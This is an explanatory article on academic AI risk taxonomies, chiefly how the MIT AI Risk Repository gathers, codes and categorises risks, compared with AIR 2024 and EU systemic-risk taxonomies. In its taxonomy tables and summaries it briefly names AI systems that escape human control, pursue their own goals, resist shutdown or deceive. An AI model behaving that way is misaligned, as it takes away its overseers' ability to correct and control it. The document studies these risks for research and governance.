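# Academic AI risk taxonomies and the MIT AI Risk Repository

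## What are AI risk taxonomies, and why did universities start to collect them?

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways artificial intelligence could do harm into named categories, using a stated rule such as what causes the harm or who suffers it. Researchers, companies and public bodies have published dozens of them, most since 2021. People use them to decide what to test before releasing a product, what a law should cover, or what a company should watch for. The taxonomies use different terms, and each leaves out much that others contain. In August 2024, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a public database that brings many of them together. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 777 risks from 43 published documents and sorted them under a common scheme (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024).

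### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a small child, and the chatbot answers with ten times the right dose. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned of this kind of failure in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a DeepMind report on the systems that generate a chatbot's text. They wrote that misinformation on medical dosages may lead users to harm themselves.

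A hazard is a potential source of harm, which in this example is the chatbot's tendency to state wrong doses. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines harm as the adverse lived experience that results from a system's deployment and operation in the world. By that definition, harm occurs when the child is poisoned, not when the wrong dose appears on the screen.

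Risk is the possibility that the hazard leads to the harm, and it depends on more than the chatbot. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Hendrycks and Mazeika, offers a compact formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign means that the factors interact, not that anyone should compute a number. Exposure covers who might come into contact with the hazard, here how many parents ask the chatbot about doses. Vulnerability covers what makes those people easier to hurt, such as a child's low body weight or a night when no pharmacy is open. The developer can address each factor separately by training the model to make fewer dosing errors, blocking dosing questions, or telling users to check every figure against the packet. A longer version of the formula divides the product by the ability to cope, which a poison helpline would increase. *Foundations for Risk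 Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses a similar scheme, with "response" as a fourth determinant alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and assesses likelihood and severity separately.

Authors do not use these terms consistently. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model which is right 99% of the time may pose a greater hazard than one which is right half the time, because people come to rely on it more heavily. In the formula's terms, the better model is a smaller hazard but people are more vulnerable to it, so "risk" would be the right word. Only three of the 43 documents in the MIT collection define risk explicitly, and each does so differently. One uses the formula above, another defines risk as the impact of uncertainty on objectives, and the third as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. Slattery and colleagues adopted a fourth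 definition, from the Society for Risk Analysis, which begins "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence".

Writers often use the names for these lists loosely, so the table defines each name as it is used from here on. It also shows what each list would contain about the wrong dose.

| Term | What it contains | The wrong dose in it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Categories, and a rule for sorting risks into them | A category such as "false or misleading information" |
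| Framework | Any published document that lists or classifies AI risks | A paragraph that names bad medical advice as a danger of chatbots |
| Repository | Single risks from many frameworks, under one common taxonomy | One row for every framework that names the danger |
| Incident database | Reports of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm | A report on this child, with a date and a product name |
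| Risk register | One organisation's working list of its own risks, usually with a rating, an owner and a planned response | A line in a hospital's list, with the name of the pharmacist who has to deal with it |

An AI risk repository records what authors think could go wrong, including many things that have never happened. The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs, includes only real cases.

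### The lists that existed before 2024

Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks from language models into six areas by kind of harm: discrimination and toxicity, information hazards (harm from true but sensitive information), misinformation (such as a wrong dose of medicine), malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and effects on jobs, access and the environment. They also marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". Bad medical advice counted as observed, and help with writing code for cyberattacks as anticipated. The labels date from the summer of 2021, when the team finished the work, and the team called the report a snapshot that would need updating. They left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and any that presupposed superintelligence.

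Shelby and colleagues, most of them at Google, started from the people affected. They gathered 172 papers and frameworks from computing research and neighbouring fields and derived five types of harm from them. Representational harms are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a group, allocative harms are unfair distributions of resources, and quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others. The other two types are interpersonal harms and harms to society. If the chatbot got doses wrong more often for parents who write in a minority language, that would be a quality-of-service harm. Where several terms clustered together, the team generally kept a dominant one that could cover the rest, judging dominance by how often the literature cited the term. The team was already collecting existing work two years before the MIT database, although its main product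 was a taxonomy rather than a table of individual risks.

Accountability is the sorting rule in Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, from the University of California, Berkeley. They restrict themselves to harm on the scale of a whole society and sort it with a chain of yes-or-no questions:

1. Is there an identifiable group primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility". Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market.
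2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm to anyone? If not, it is "willful indifference".
5. Do they act for a state? The answer separates criminal from state weaponization.

A single poisoned child falls outside this tree, but harm to individuals counts as societal once it is widespread enough. If a company sells a health chatbot around the world in good faith and it injures thousands of people, the harm falls under the third question. If the company foresaw the danger and sold the chatbot anyway for profit, the same injuries fall under the fourth.

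Critch and Russell borrowed the method from safety engineers, who use fault trees to check that they haven't missed any path to a failure. Since every question has both a "yes" and a "no" branch, every case fits into some category. They concede that this guarantees little, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive but wouldn't help anyone. In their view, a taxonomy is worthwhile when it reveals new risks or suggests useful interventions. A later work, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects that their scheme ignores how many humans take part in causing a catastrophe and does not explicitly address human extinction, though one of the stories in *TASRA* has it as a possible ending.

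*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, sorts catastrophic risks by source. Its four sources are malicious use (an intentional cause), races between companies or armies (structural), careless organisations (accidental), and "rogue" AIs that escape human control (internal). The wrong dose does not fit naturally into any of these groups, though the carelessness that let it through might well belong in the third.

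Nobody can merge these four lists by matching their headings, because a single event can fit headings that describe different things. "Misinformation" is something that happens to people, while "worse than expected" describes a developer's foresight. Slattery and colleagues had the same problem with their larger collection and eventually built two taxonomies, one for causes and one for hazards and harms.

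### Confused words and missing risks

The MIT team gives "privacy" as an example of a word that different documents use for different harms. The DeepMind report uses it for two quite different harms even within one list. A model may leak an address that it memorised from its training text, or it may correctly infer details of a politician's private life from public traces, even if those details were never in the training text. Both violate the person's privacy, but they need different remedies. Technical protection of the training data addresses the leak, while the inference calls for limits on what the model will deduce about people.

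Confusion also arises when one risk has several names. One author could classify the wrong dose as misinformation, another as users' excessive trust in machines, and a third as unreliable software. The MIT scheme has a category for each of these. Shelby and colleagues complained in 2022 that different terms for similar harms undermine communication between groups working on the same systems.

In 2024 the MIT scheme divided hazards and harms into seven domains and 23 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues checked which subdomains each document mentioned. On average, a document mentioned 34% of them. The narrowest documents mentioned two, and the broadest, a 2024 work by Gabriel and colleagues, mentioned 16. According to the launch announcement from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, nearly a quarter of the frameworks covered less than a fifth of the subdomains. The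 paper gives the average as "7 out of 23 (34%)", but seven out of 23 is 30%. Since 34% of 23 is nearly eight, the seven may have been rounded down.

Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents and the welfare of AI systems in 2%. False or misleading information, the category that most obviously covers the wrong dose, appeared in 39%. A hospital that picked one of the documents at random as its checklist would more likely than not have found nothing on the subject.

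The 34% average is partly a product of the method. The team extended an earlier taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues to cover everything in the documents, so almost any single document would cover only part of it. Ten of the 43 documents deal only with large language models. The figure also doesn't measure how well a document treats the risks it mentions. But the team had already excluded documents about a single sector, location or category of risk. The rest were meant to be fairly broad, and on average they still mentioned only about a third of the subdomains. That seems enough to conclude that nobody should rely on one list.

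It is less clear how much damage the fragmentation does. Peter Slattery, who led the project, and his colleagues argue that without an agreed list, developers are more likely to write incomplete safety plans, and evaluators and lawmakers are less able to see the full range of threats. At the launch, Slattery said he worried about "collective blind spots" among decision-makers who consult incomplete overviews without knowing it. This is plausible, and the team gives examples, but it did not measure the effect. In a 2022 roadmap, the Trade and Technology Council of the United States and the European Union had already called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for managing AI risk across borders.

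### Who began to collect, and when

Academics had written much of the material themselves. Of the 43 documents, 26 had a corresponding author at a university, 11 had one in industry, and six had one in government, an international body or a non-governmental organisation. The field lacked a systematic search. Most earlier reviews were narrative surveys, in which researchers discuss the literature they happen to know. In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance where they will search and what they will include. Academics in health and psychology do this routinely.

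The MIT team registered such a plan in April 2024 and ran its database searches on 4 April. Slattery and colleagues published the result on 14 August 2024. The project was a collaboration between MIT FutureTech, a research group on the technical and economic foundations of computing, the University of Queensland, KU Leuven, the research group Ready Research, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks) and Harmony Intelligence, a company that tests AI systems for safety. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported the team's warning that the database could still miss risks because of the researchers' own bias, because new dangers emerge, and because some risks belong to particular fields.

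The project has since grown into an ongoing programme, the MIT AI Risk Initiative. According to its *About Us* page, the group has collected more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks. The page also describes a catalogue of incidents, which the group develops with the AI Incident Database, and a map of AI laws and governance documents, which it develops with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Meanwhile, other researchers have published new taxonomies.

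### What a catalogue leaves open

Bad medical advice and an engineered pandemic each get a row in a database of AI risks, but extracting them from their sources does not establish how likely or severe they are. Someone has to judge how much each risk matters. The MIT team planned from the start to ask experts, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the answers of 272 of them. They took part in a Delphi study, in which participants see anonymous summaries of each other's views and may revise their own.

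An organisation can download the database without acting on the risks it lists. In 2024 Neil Thompson, who heads MIT FutureTech, described it as a checklist for finding shortcomings in what organisations do. The plan was to review the public documents of influential AI developers and large companies to see whether they respond to risks in proportion to the experts' concern.

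## How is the MIT AI Risk Repository built?

In the fullest account of how the MIT AI Risk Repository was built, published in *Patterns* in March 2026, Slattery and colleagues count 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Each entry is one risk as one document states it, so the same danger can appear in many entries. The team found the first 43 documents through a systematic search in 2024 and added the other 31 later, on recommendation.

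### Finding the documents

The team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. A record matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained at least one term from each of three groups:

- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
- "framework", "review" or a word beginning with "taxonom"
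- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

The written description of the search also lists "overview", but the printed query omits it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* could therefore match only if its abstract or keywords contained one of the other words.

A query this broad returns mostly irrelevant papers. Two authors each labelled a random 1% of the results, 264 records in total, which implies about 26,000 records, or about 13,000 if 264 is the sum of two separate samples. To avoid reading every record, they used ASReview, a program that learns from its user's decisions. Each time the reader marks a record as relevant or irrelevant, the program re-ranks the unread records and shows the top one. Relevant papers should come up early, but it is hard to know when to stop reading.

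Screening was meant to stop once four conditions held. First, the readers had to have found four key papers chosen in advance, including *TASRA*. Second, they had to have screened at least twice as many records as they expected to be relevant. Third, they had to have screened more than 10% of the total. Fourth, the last 50 records had to contain nothing relevant. The last three conditions held, but one key paper was still several thousand places down the queue, which the authors attribute to a bug in the ranking model. After they switched to a different model, both readers found the missing paper within the first two records. The readers then rechecked rejected records until another 50 in a row contained nothing relevant.

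These stopping rules aim to catch 95% of the relevant records, so even a successful search would miss about one in 20. The buried key paper casts some doubt on whether the team reached that target, since the readers noticed the problem only because they already knew the paper existed. The second model and the check on rejected records make it unlikely that the search missed many more, but they don't rule this out.

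Before they started, the two readers tested themselves on 23 random records and agreed on 21 (91%). This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because nearly all the records were irrelevant and two people who rejected everything would have agreed every time.

The team also excluded book chapters, theses, editorials, work on a single product such as the image generator DALL-E, and papers that only discuss someone else's taxonomy. It added two exclusions after registering its plan: documents about one category of risk, and documents about sources of risk or methods of risk assessment. Slattery and colleagues disclose these additions, and reviewers often refine their rules after seeing what a search returns. The exclusion for sources of risk covers only very abstract discussions, so it may not contradict the inclusion of *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, one of the four key papers.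 Still, the case shows that the team left much to the judgement of whoever read each document.

One author read the full text of every remaining candidate. A second reader checked 10% of them and agreed in every case. The team then sent its provisional list to the included documents' authors and other experts, and asked what was missing. It also looked through everything the included documents cited and everything that cited them. A single author screened the documents found in these steps.

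### Copying out the risks

Five authors shared the extraction. For each risk, they recorded the source's title, author and year, the name and description of the category and subcategory in which it appeared, and the page number. They kept the original wording so anyone can check a row against its source.

The number of entries a document adds to the MIT AI Risk Repository depends partly on how finely the extractor divides its risks. The 13 documents added in December 2024 included a taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues with more than 300 categories, drawn from laws and company policies (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Updates*, 2024). Yet all 13 documents together contributed only about 300 entries (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). Whoever extracted Zeng's taxonomy must have stopped at a coarser level than its most detailed one, which is a sensible choice for a readable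 database.

Two of the 74 documents have no coded rows because they contain no risks that the team could code. They are a test report on a credit-risk model and a 2024 article on the benefits and concerns of AI. Of the 1,725 entries, 1,506 (87%) have a code in the Domain Taxonomy.

### Starting from someone else's scheme

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. Researchers choose the published scheme that seems closest to their purpose and sort their material into it. They look for themes in whatever does not fit, revise the scheme to include them, and sort again, until everything relevant has a place. This is quicker than creating categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting scheme shapes how researchers read documents and may distort those written from another point of view.

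The team applied the method twice, once for causes and once for harms, because neither kind of category fits inside the other. "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" could cover both a biased hiring tool and a chatbot that leaks addresses. "Noisy training data" is much narrower, but it does not specify whether anyone meant harm.

The repository's classification of causes began with Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The paper separates dangers that arise before deployment from those that arise after it, and gives four possible causes for each: someone's purpose, a mistake, the environment, or the AI's own development. Together these make eight pathways. For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain belongs to the pathway "after deployment, on purpose".

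To turn this into a coding scheme, the team separated the cause of a risk from the intent behind it. Three authors then coded a sample and found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing are causes too, so they replaced it with "actor". Two authors coded another sample and reduced each question to two main answers plus "other". In the last round, four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" blurred the difference between an agent and a tool, since people kill with guns but a gun is not an actor, and the team changed the word to "entity". Another suggested recording how severe and how probable each risk is, which the team left for later.

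To classify harms, the team began with a 2022 conference paper by Weidinger and colleagues, a successor to their DeepMind report. The paper has six areas and 20 types of risk. One author sorted 100 entries into these categories. The entries that did not fit were most often about technical failures and security weaknesses, so the team added a seventh domain and several subdomains, including ones for competitive pressure and governance failure. After a second batch of 100, the team reworded labels that applied only to language models. The same author then coded the remaining 577 entries of the first release. When the co-authors reviewed the result, they split one subdomain in two, separating AI systems that pursue their own goals from those that merely have dangerous abilities.

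The choice of starting taxonomy affected the repository's domains. Weidinger's scheme was a reasonable place to start because it was detailed and widely cited, but it had no heading for AI safety and failures. The team had to add that domain, which now holds more entries than any other. If the team had started from a taxonomy of catastrophic risks, it would probably have ended up with different domains, even with the same entries.

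### The Causal Taxonomy

The finished Causal Taxonomy puts three questions to every entry.

| Question | Main values | When the coder chooses "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human, AI | Something else causes it, or the source is ambiguous |
| Intent: is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, unintentional | The source leaves the intent open, or allows for both |
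| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Pre-deployment, post-deployment | The source gives no clear time, or covers both periods |

"Deployment" here means that end users, not only developers, are using the product. "Intentional" does not have to mean malicious, and an AI system can also count as acting intentionally.

Coders answer these questions according to how the source presents each entry. The team took this rule from grounded theory, a social research tradition that builds categories from the material itself. To illustrate it for coders, the team invented three statements about bias that could all describe the same hiring tool but are coded differently for intent. The first, that developers could deliberately design an AI to be biased against some groups, is coded as intentional. The second, that an AI may accidentally become biased because its training data are incomplete, is coded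 as unintentional. The third, "AI may have unfair bias against some groups", doesn't specify intent, so it is coded as "other" under the final scheme.

The codes therefore record how authors describe risks, not what causes harm. When ITPro covered the launch, it summarised the causal codes as "it's the machine's fault", because 51% of entries then named AI as the cause. That share has since fallen to 42%, most likely because the newer documents use different phrasing. Slattery and colleagues slip into the same reading when they suggest that regulators could use training requirements for the share of risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for the share that come from AI. That would make sense only if the wording of the sources matched the real causes.

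A risk is also coded "Other" whether a paper says it arises both before and after deployment or doesn't mention timing at all. The first draft of the scheme had separate codes for "both" and "unclear", but the team merged them for simplicity. As a result, a developer cannot filter for risks that span a product's whole life.

### The Domain Taxonomy

The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomain names below are the team's, in a few cases shortened.

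| Domain | Subdomain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination & toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal or demeaning treatment, such as wrongly refused loans |
| | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Hate speech, violent or sexual material, dangerous advice |
| | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Worse results for some users, such as speakers of less common languages |
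| 2 Privacy & security | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Leaking sensitive information or correctly inferring it |
| | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Weak points in models, software tools or hardware |
| 3 Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information | Errors that nobody intended |
| | 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised content that leaves people without shared facts |
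| 4 Malicious actors & misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Propaganda, mass monitoring, automated censorship |
| | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | People using AI to write malware or build weapons |
| | 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Impersonation, blackmail, plagiarism |
| 5 Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Trust beyond what a system can do, emotional dependence |
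| | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Handing over important decisions, losing skills |
| 6 Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Control of AI by a few companies or states |
| | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Job losses, worse pay and conditions |
| | 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Synthetic work that displaces artists, writers or programmers |
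| | 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Races that reward cutting corners on safety |
| | 6.5 Governance failure | Slow regulation, unclear liability |
| | 6.6 Environmental harm | Use of energy, water and rare metals |
| 7 AI system safety, failures & limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Systems that act against their designers' aims or resist shutdown |
| | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Abilities such as deception, hacking or weapon design |
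| | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Failure at a task or under unusual conditions |
| | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Decisions that nobody can explain or audit |
| | 7.5 AI welfare and rights | Mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient |
| | 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Harm from AI systems that interact with each other |

The article lists weapons as 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, but the repository's public web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists them in the reverse order. Citations of these numbers should therefore include the names.

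### Two entries, coded

Slattery and colleagues quote several real entries to explain the causal codes, but publish only one code for each. The table shows two of those entries, with the remaining values filled in by applying the published definitions.

| | Energy use | Software tools |
|---|---|---|
| What the source states | Generative models need a lot of electricity, cooling water and hardware that contains rare metals | The complex tools for building language models "could bring threats to the developed LLM" |
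| Entity | AI, though human is arguable | Other (the team's code) |
| Intent | Unintentional | Other |
| Timing | Other (the team's code) | Pre-deployment, though other is arguable |
| Subdomain | 6.6 Environmental harm | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |

The energy entry gets "other" for timing because a model uses power both while developers train it and while people use it. Its entity is harder to code because electricity use doesn't fit well with the team's definition of the "AI" value, a "decision or action made by an AI system", and people chose to build the data centre. But the team's coders attributed environmental entries to AI more often than to humans.

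For the software entry, the team coded the entity as "other" because either a person or an AI could exploit the tools. The intent is also "other" because the source does not specify whether the threat is an attack or an accident. Developers use these tools before release, which suggests pre-deployment timing, although an attacker might exploit the weakness only afterwards. Subdomain 2.2 clearly fits because its definition mentions software development toolchains. In each entry, the domain is clear, but at least one causal code is debatable.

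### One entry, one subdomain

Some entries are harder to place in a domain because the subdomains overlap, as the authors acknowledge. Each entry gets only the subdomain that the coder judges most relevant. An entry about the wrong dose of medicine could go under 3.1, whose description uses misleading drug advice as an example, or under 1.2, whose description includes "hazardous or misleading high-risk advice".

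The overlap between subdomains 4.2 and 7.2 matters more. Subdomain 4.2 covers people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons. Subdomain 7.2 covers the abilities of the AI itself, including hacking and weapons development, whether the eventual harm comes from a malicious person, a system with the wrong goals or a malfunction. The same event, such as a model explaining to a terrorist how to make a pathogen, can therefore fall under either subdomain, depending on whether the source describes what people do with AI or what the AI is able to do. A warning that terrorists could use AI to design bioweapons belongs in 4.2, while a warning that models may learn to help design bioweapons belongs in 7.2.

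The team's coding fits this pattern. The team coded humans as the causal entity in 76% of the entries under 4.2 and AI as the causal entity in 90% of those under 7.2. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) has entries only in these two subdomains.

The boundary between 4.2 and 7.2 probably became unclear in the last round of revision, when 7.2 was split from 7.1 to separate what a system is able to do from how a misaligned system behaves. A biosecurity analyst needs to search both 4.2 and 7.2, because filtering the database for 4.2 alone will miss warnings about the same weapons under 7.2.

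### Four versions

| Version | Documents | Entries | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, August 2024 | 43 | 777 | First release, with 23 subdomains |
| 2, December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 | Added 13 documents, including official ones from the US, the UK and China |
| 3, April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | Added nine documents and a subdomain for multi-agent risks |
| 4, December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | Added nine documents, including work on robots and on AI that does science |

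Multi-agent risks come from interactions between AI systems that may each be safe alone. Slattery and colleagues cite an experiment on driving models, some trained on American and some on Indian conventions for letting emergency vehicles pass. Although each model was trained to clear a path, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

The MIT AI Risk Repository reported adding about 200 risk categories in December 2025, but the totals for versions 3 and 4 differ by only 113. Corrections to older entries might explain the discrepancy. More surprisingly, nine documents added about 600 entries in April 2025, not far short of the 777 that the team had taken from its first 43 documents. A few very detailed documents can therefore change the make-up of the whole database.

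A fifth version does not seem to exist yet. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository's web page still gave 74 frameworks, and in August its site index listed the December 2025 update but no newer one. The team had planned quarterly updates for 2025 but produced only two. In the 2026 article, it promises two review cycles a year and says that the repository depends on continued institutional support. It also promises to mark the website as a static archive if it can no longer maintain the repository. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds the work and, according to the team, had no part in the design or analysis.

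### How well do the authors answer the obvious objections?

A single reviewer coded each entry and discussed it with colleagues where that seemed useful, so there is no second set of codes to compare with the first. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate coding would reduce bias and error, and that they have not tested whether outsiders can apply the taxonomies reliably. They cite extensive calibration and their practice of copying risks verbatim as safeguards, but neither fully resolves the problem. The agreement figures they report come from deciding which documents to include, which is a different and easier task. Verbatim copying protects against misquotation, but a coder can still put an accurate quotation in the wrong category.

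Entries on the concentration of power divide almost equally between intentional, unintentional and other. "The AI Risk Repository" takes mixed results like these as a sign that the literature is contested or inconsistent, or that the risk is complex. Inconsistent coding would produce the same pattern, and nobody can tell these explanations apart without a measure of agreement between coders. Two outsiders could easily get one by coding a few hundred rows of the public spreadsheet, and their results would show which subdomains people can tell apart.

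The article does not list duplicate entries among its limitations. The database repeats risks across documents by design, because it is meant to show what each document contains. This repetition is harder to justify when the documents are closely related. The collection includes three successive taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, and the 2021 and 2022 versions each cover 13 subdomains. It also includes both the interim and final editions of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. The repetition matters little to a reader browsing risks, but anyone who counts rows will count some authors two or three times.

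The team explains that it lacked the resources to find and translate documents that are not in English. The collection includes work from Chinese institutions, among them the standards committee TC260 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but only texts available in English. The Scopus query filtered by language automatically, so nobody knows how many documents the filter removed. Running the query again without the filter would at least give a count.

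The authors acknowledge that the categories simplify. Many harms arise from the interaction between people and AI, but coders must choose one or the other as the responsible entity. Companies often retrain and update a model after release, so "before deployment" and "after deployment" are not cleanly separate. The database also leaves out likelihood, severity and how risks affect one another. These limitations are acceptable in a catalogue, provided that users know about them.

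The looser search for updates seems the most serious weakness, and it is missing from the list of limitations. The team ran its database queries only once, in April 2024. Since then it has relied on a public form, its contacts with authors and conversations with experts. It received 44 recommendations up to March 2025 and accepted 22, then received another 78 up to December 2025 and accepted nine. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, at least one reviewer screens each suggestion, and a single author both extracts and codes the risks. The team keeps a public record of what it accepts and rejects, which helps, but the record doesn't include documents that nobody recommended.

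Some later additions also fit poorly with the original rules. The team excludes documents about only one category of risk, yet it added one about harm to animals and another about multi-agent systems, each with entries in a single subdomain. Both fill real gaps, and the multi-agent paper led to a new category. But they suggest that the team now looks partly for what is missing, rather than only sampling the literature by fixed criteria.

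About 950 of the 1,725 entries (55%) date from after the first release. "Systematic review" describes the 2024 version well but the current one only partly. Repeating the April 2024 search with the same query and two readers would show how many documents the recommendations have missed.

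## How do other taxonomies published since 2024 divide up the same risks?

The MIT team sorted risks that other authors had already described. Around the same time, several groups started from different material, such as laws, company rules, news reports or theories of how agents cooperate, and arrived at quite different categories. For example, if a chatbot tells a parent to give ten times the right dose of fever medicine, one scheme would file the mistake under advice in regulated professions and another under physical harm. A third would count it only if it happened on a large scale, and a fourth would exclude it because it involves only one AI system.

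### What laws and company rules forbid

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), draws on eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The company documents are mostly acceptable use policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. The team read the policies line by line, noted each risk mentioned and merged risks that differed only in wording. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google prohibited the unlicensed practice of medicine with its Gemma models. The team put both rules in a category called "advice in heavily regulated industries", which would probably also cover advice to take the wrong dose of a medicine. Accounting and government services each became a separate category because Google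 was the only developer whose rules mentioned them.

The team grouped the resulting 314 detailed categories into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. The four broadest are system and operational risks (38 of the 314), content safety risks (79), societal risks (52), and legal and rights-related risks (145).

The last group is so large because the team generated categories by combining lists. For privacy, it combined every type of violation with every type of sensitive data, which gave 72 categories. For discrimination, it combined discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as religion, caste and pregnancy, which gave another 60. Together these make up 132 of the 314 categories (42%). This detail is useful to testers, who may want to know whether a model that protects people's health data also protects their location. But having 314 categories doesn't mean that the scheme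 covers 314 separate dangers, or that it is ten times as broad as a scheme with 30.

The AIR 2024 taxonomy works best for testing models. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, takes its structure from the taxonomy's four levels. A prohibited use is easy to turn into a test question because the tester can ask the model to do it and see whether it refuses.

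A taxonomy built from prohibitions also reflects the choices of the governments and companies that wrote them. "Subverting state authority" is a category because Chinese regulations and the policies of Chinese companies forbid it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that making companies avoid some of these "risks" amounts to censorship. Harm to workers is a category only because a 2023 US executive order mentioned it; none of the company policies did. The categories can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI removed its specific entry on the military and warfare when it rewrote its usage policies in January 2024, but the entry remains in the taxonomy because the team also coded the old version.

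Such a scheme omits any danger that nobody has yet prohibited. The team also excluded responsible scaling policies, in which companies describe how they will track dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and decide whether to release a model. It wanted only uses that companies legally prohibit, because these can be compared most directly with binding law. This was reasonable for its purpose, but it removed the company documents that deal most directly with catastrophe. The remaining documents often mentioned system security, but only six of 13 sets of company policies explicitly discussed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems.

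Zeng and colleagues conclude that governments regulate fewer risks than companies already prohibit, and that governments may therefore have room to add requirements. The figures for Europe depend heavily on what counts as regulation. EU rules mention 23 of the 45 mid-level categories if the count includes recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims, but the EU AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven.

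### One legal definition, two lists

The AI Act also defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, and it must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or the harm they could do to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The Act gives examples but no taxonomy, so researchers have had to develop their own.

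For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), researchers sorted the Act's own examples into four categories and gave these to their participants:

- disruptions of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks
- negative effects on democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious risks to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

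Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) used the same definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* but looked for the risks in academic literature. They selected 86 of 1,781 documents and derived 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

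Each list covers a risk that the other leaves out. The list of four has no heading for loss of control, although the Act's recitals mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The list of 13 has one, but it has no heading for public health, which is part of the legal definition. A popular chatbot that told thousands of parents the wrong dose would arguably meet the Act's test of scale, but it would fit none of the 13 categories well.

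Uuk and colleagues' search method probably explains some of their findings. In a trial, they compared a broad search with one that required exact phrases such as "existential risk" or "societal harm". About 25% of the narrower search's results were relevant, compared with 13% of the broader one's, so they chose the narrower search. This saved a lot of reading, but papers on medical errors or job losses rarely use those phrases, even when the harm they describe is enormous. The team lists missing keywords among the review's possible limitations. However, three reviewers independently screened every title and abstract, which is more checking than the MIT team did.

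The 13 categories also overlap because they describe different kinds of things. "Environment" is something that is harmed, "governance" is a failure that allows harm, and "irreversible change" is a feature that the worst outcomes in any category could share. If a government used AI surveillance to end free elections permanently, a coder could choose democracy, power, fundamental rights or irreversible change. Uuk and colleagues present the taxonomy as a first version based on a rapid review, and say they did not assess whether the risks are plausible. They list the categories alphabetically to avoid ranking them. Slattery is a co-author, so agreement between this taxonomy and MIT's is not independent confirmation of either.

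### What has already happened

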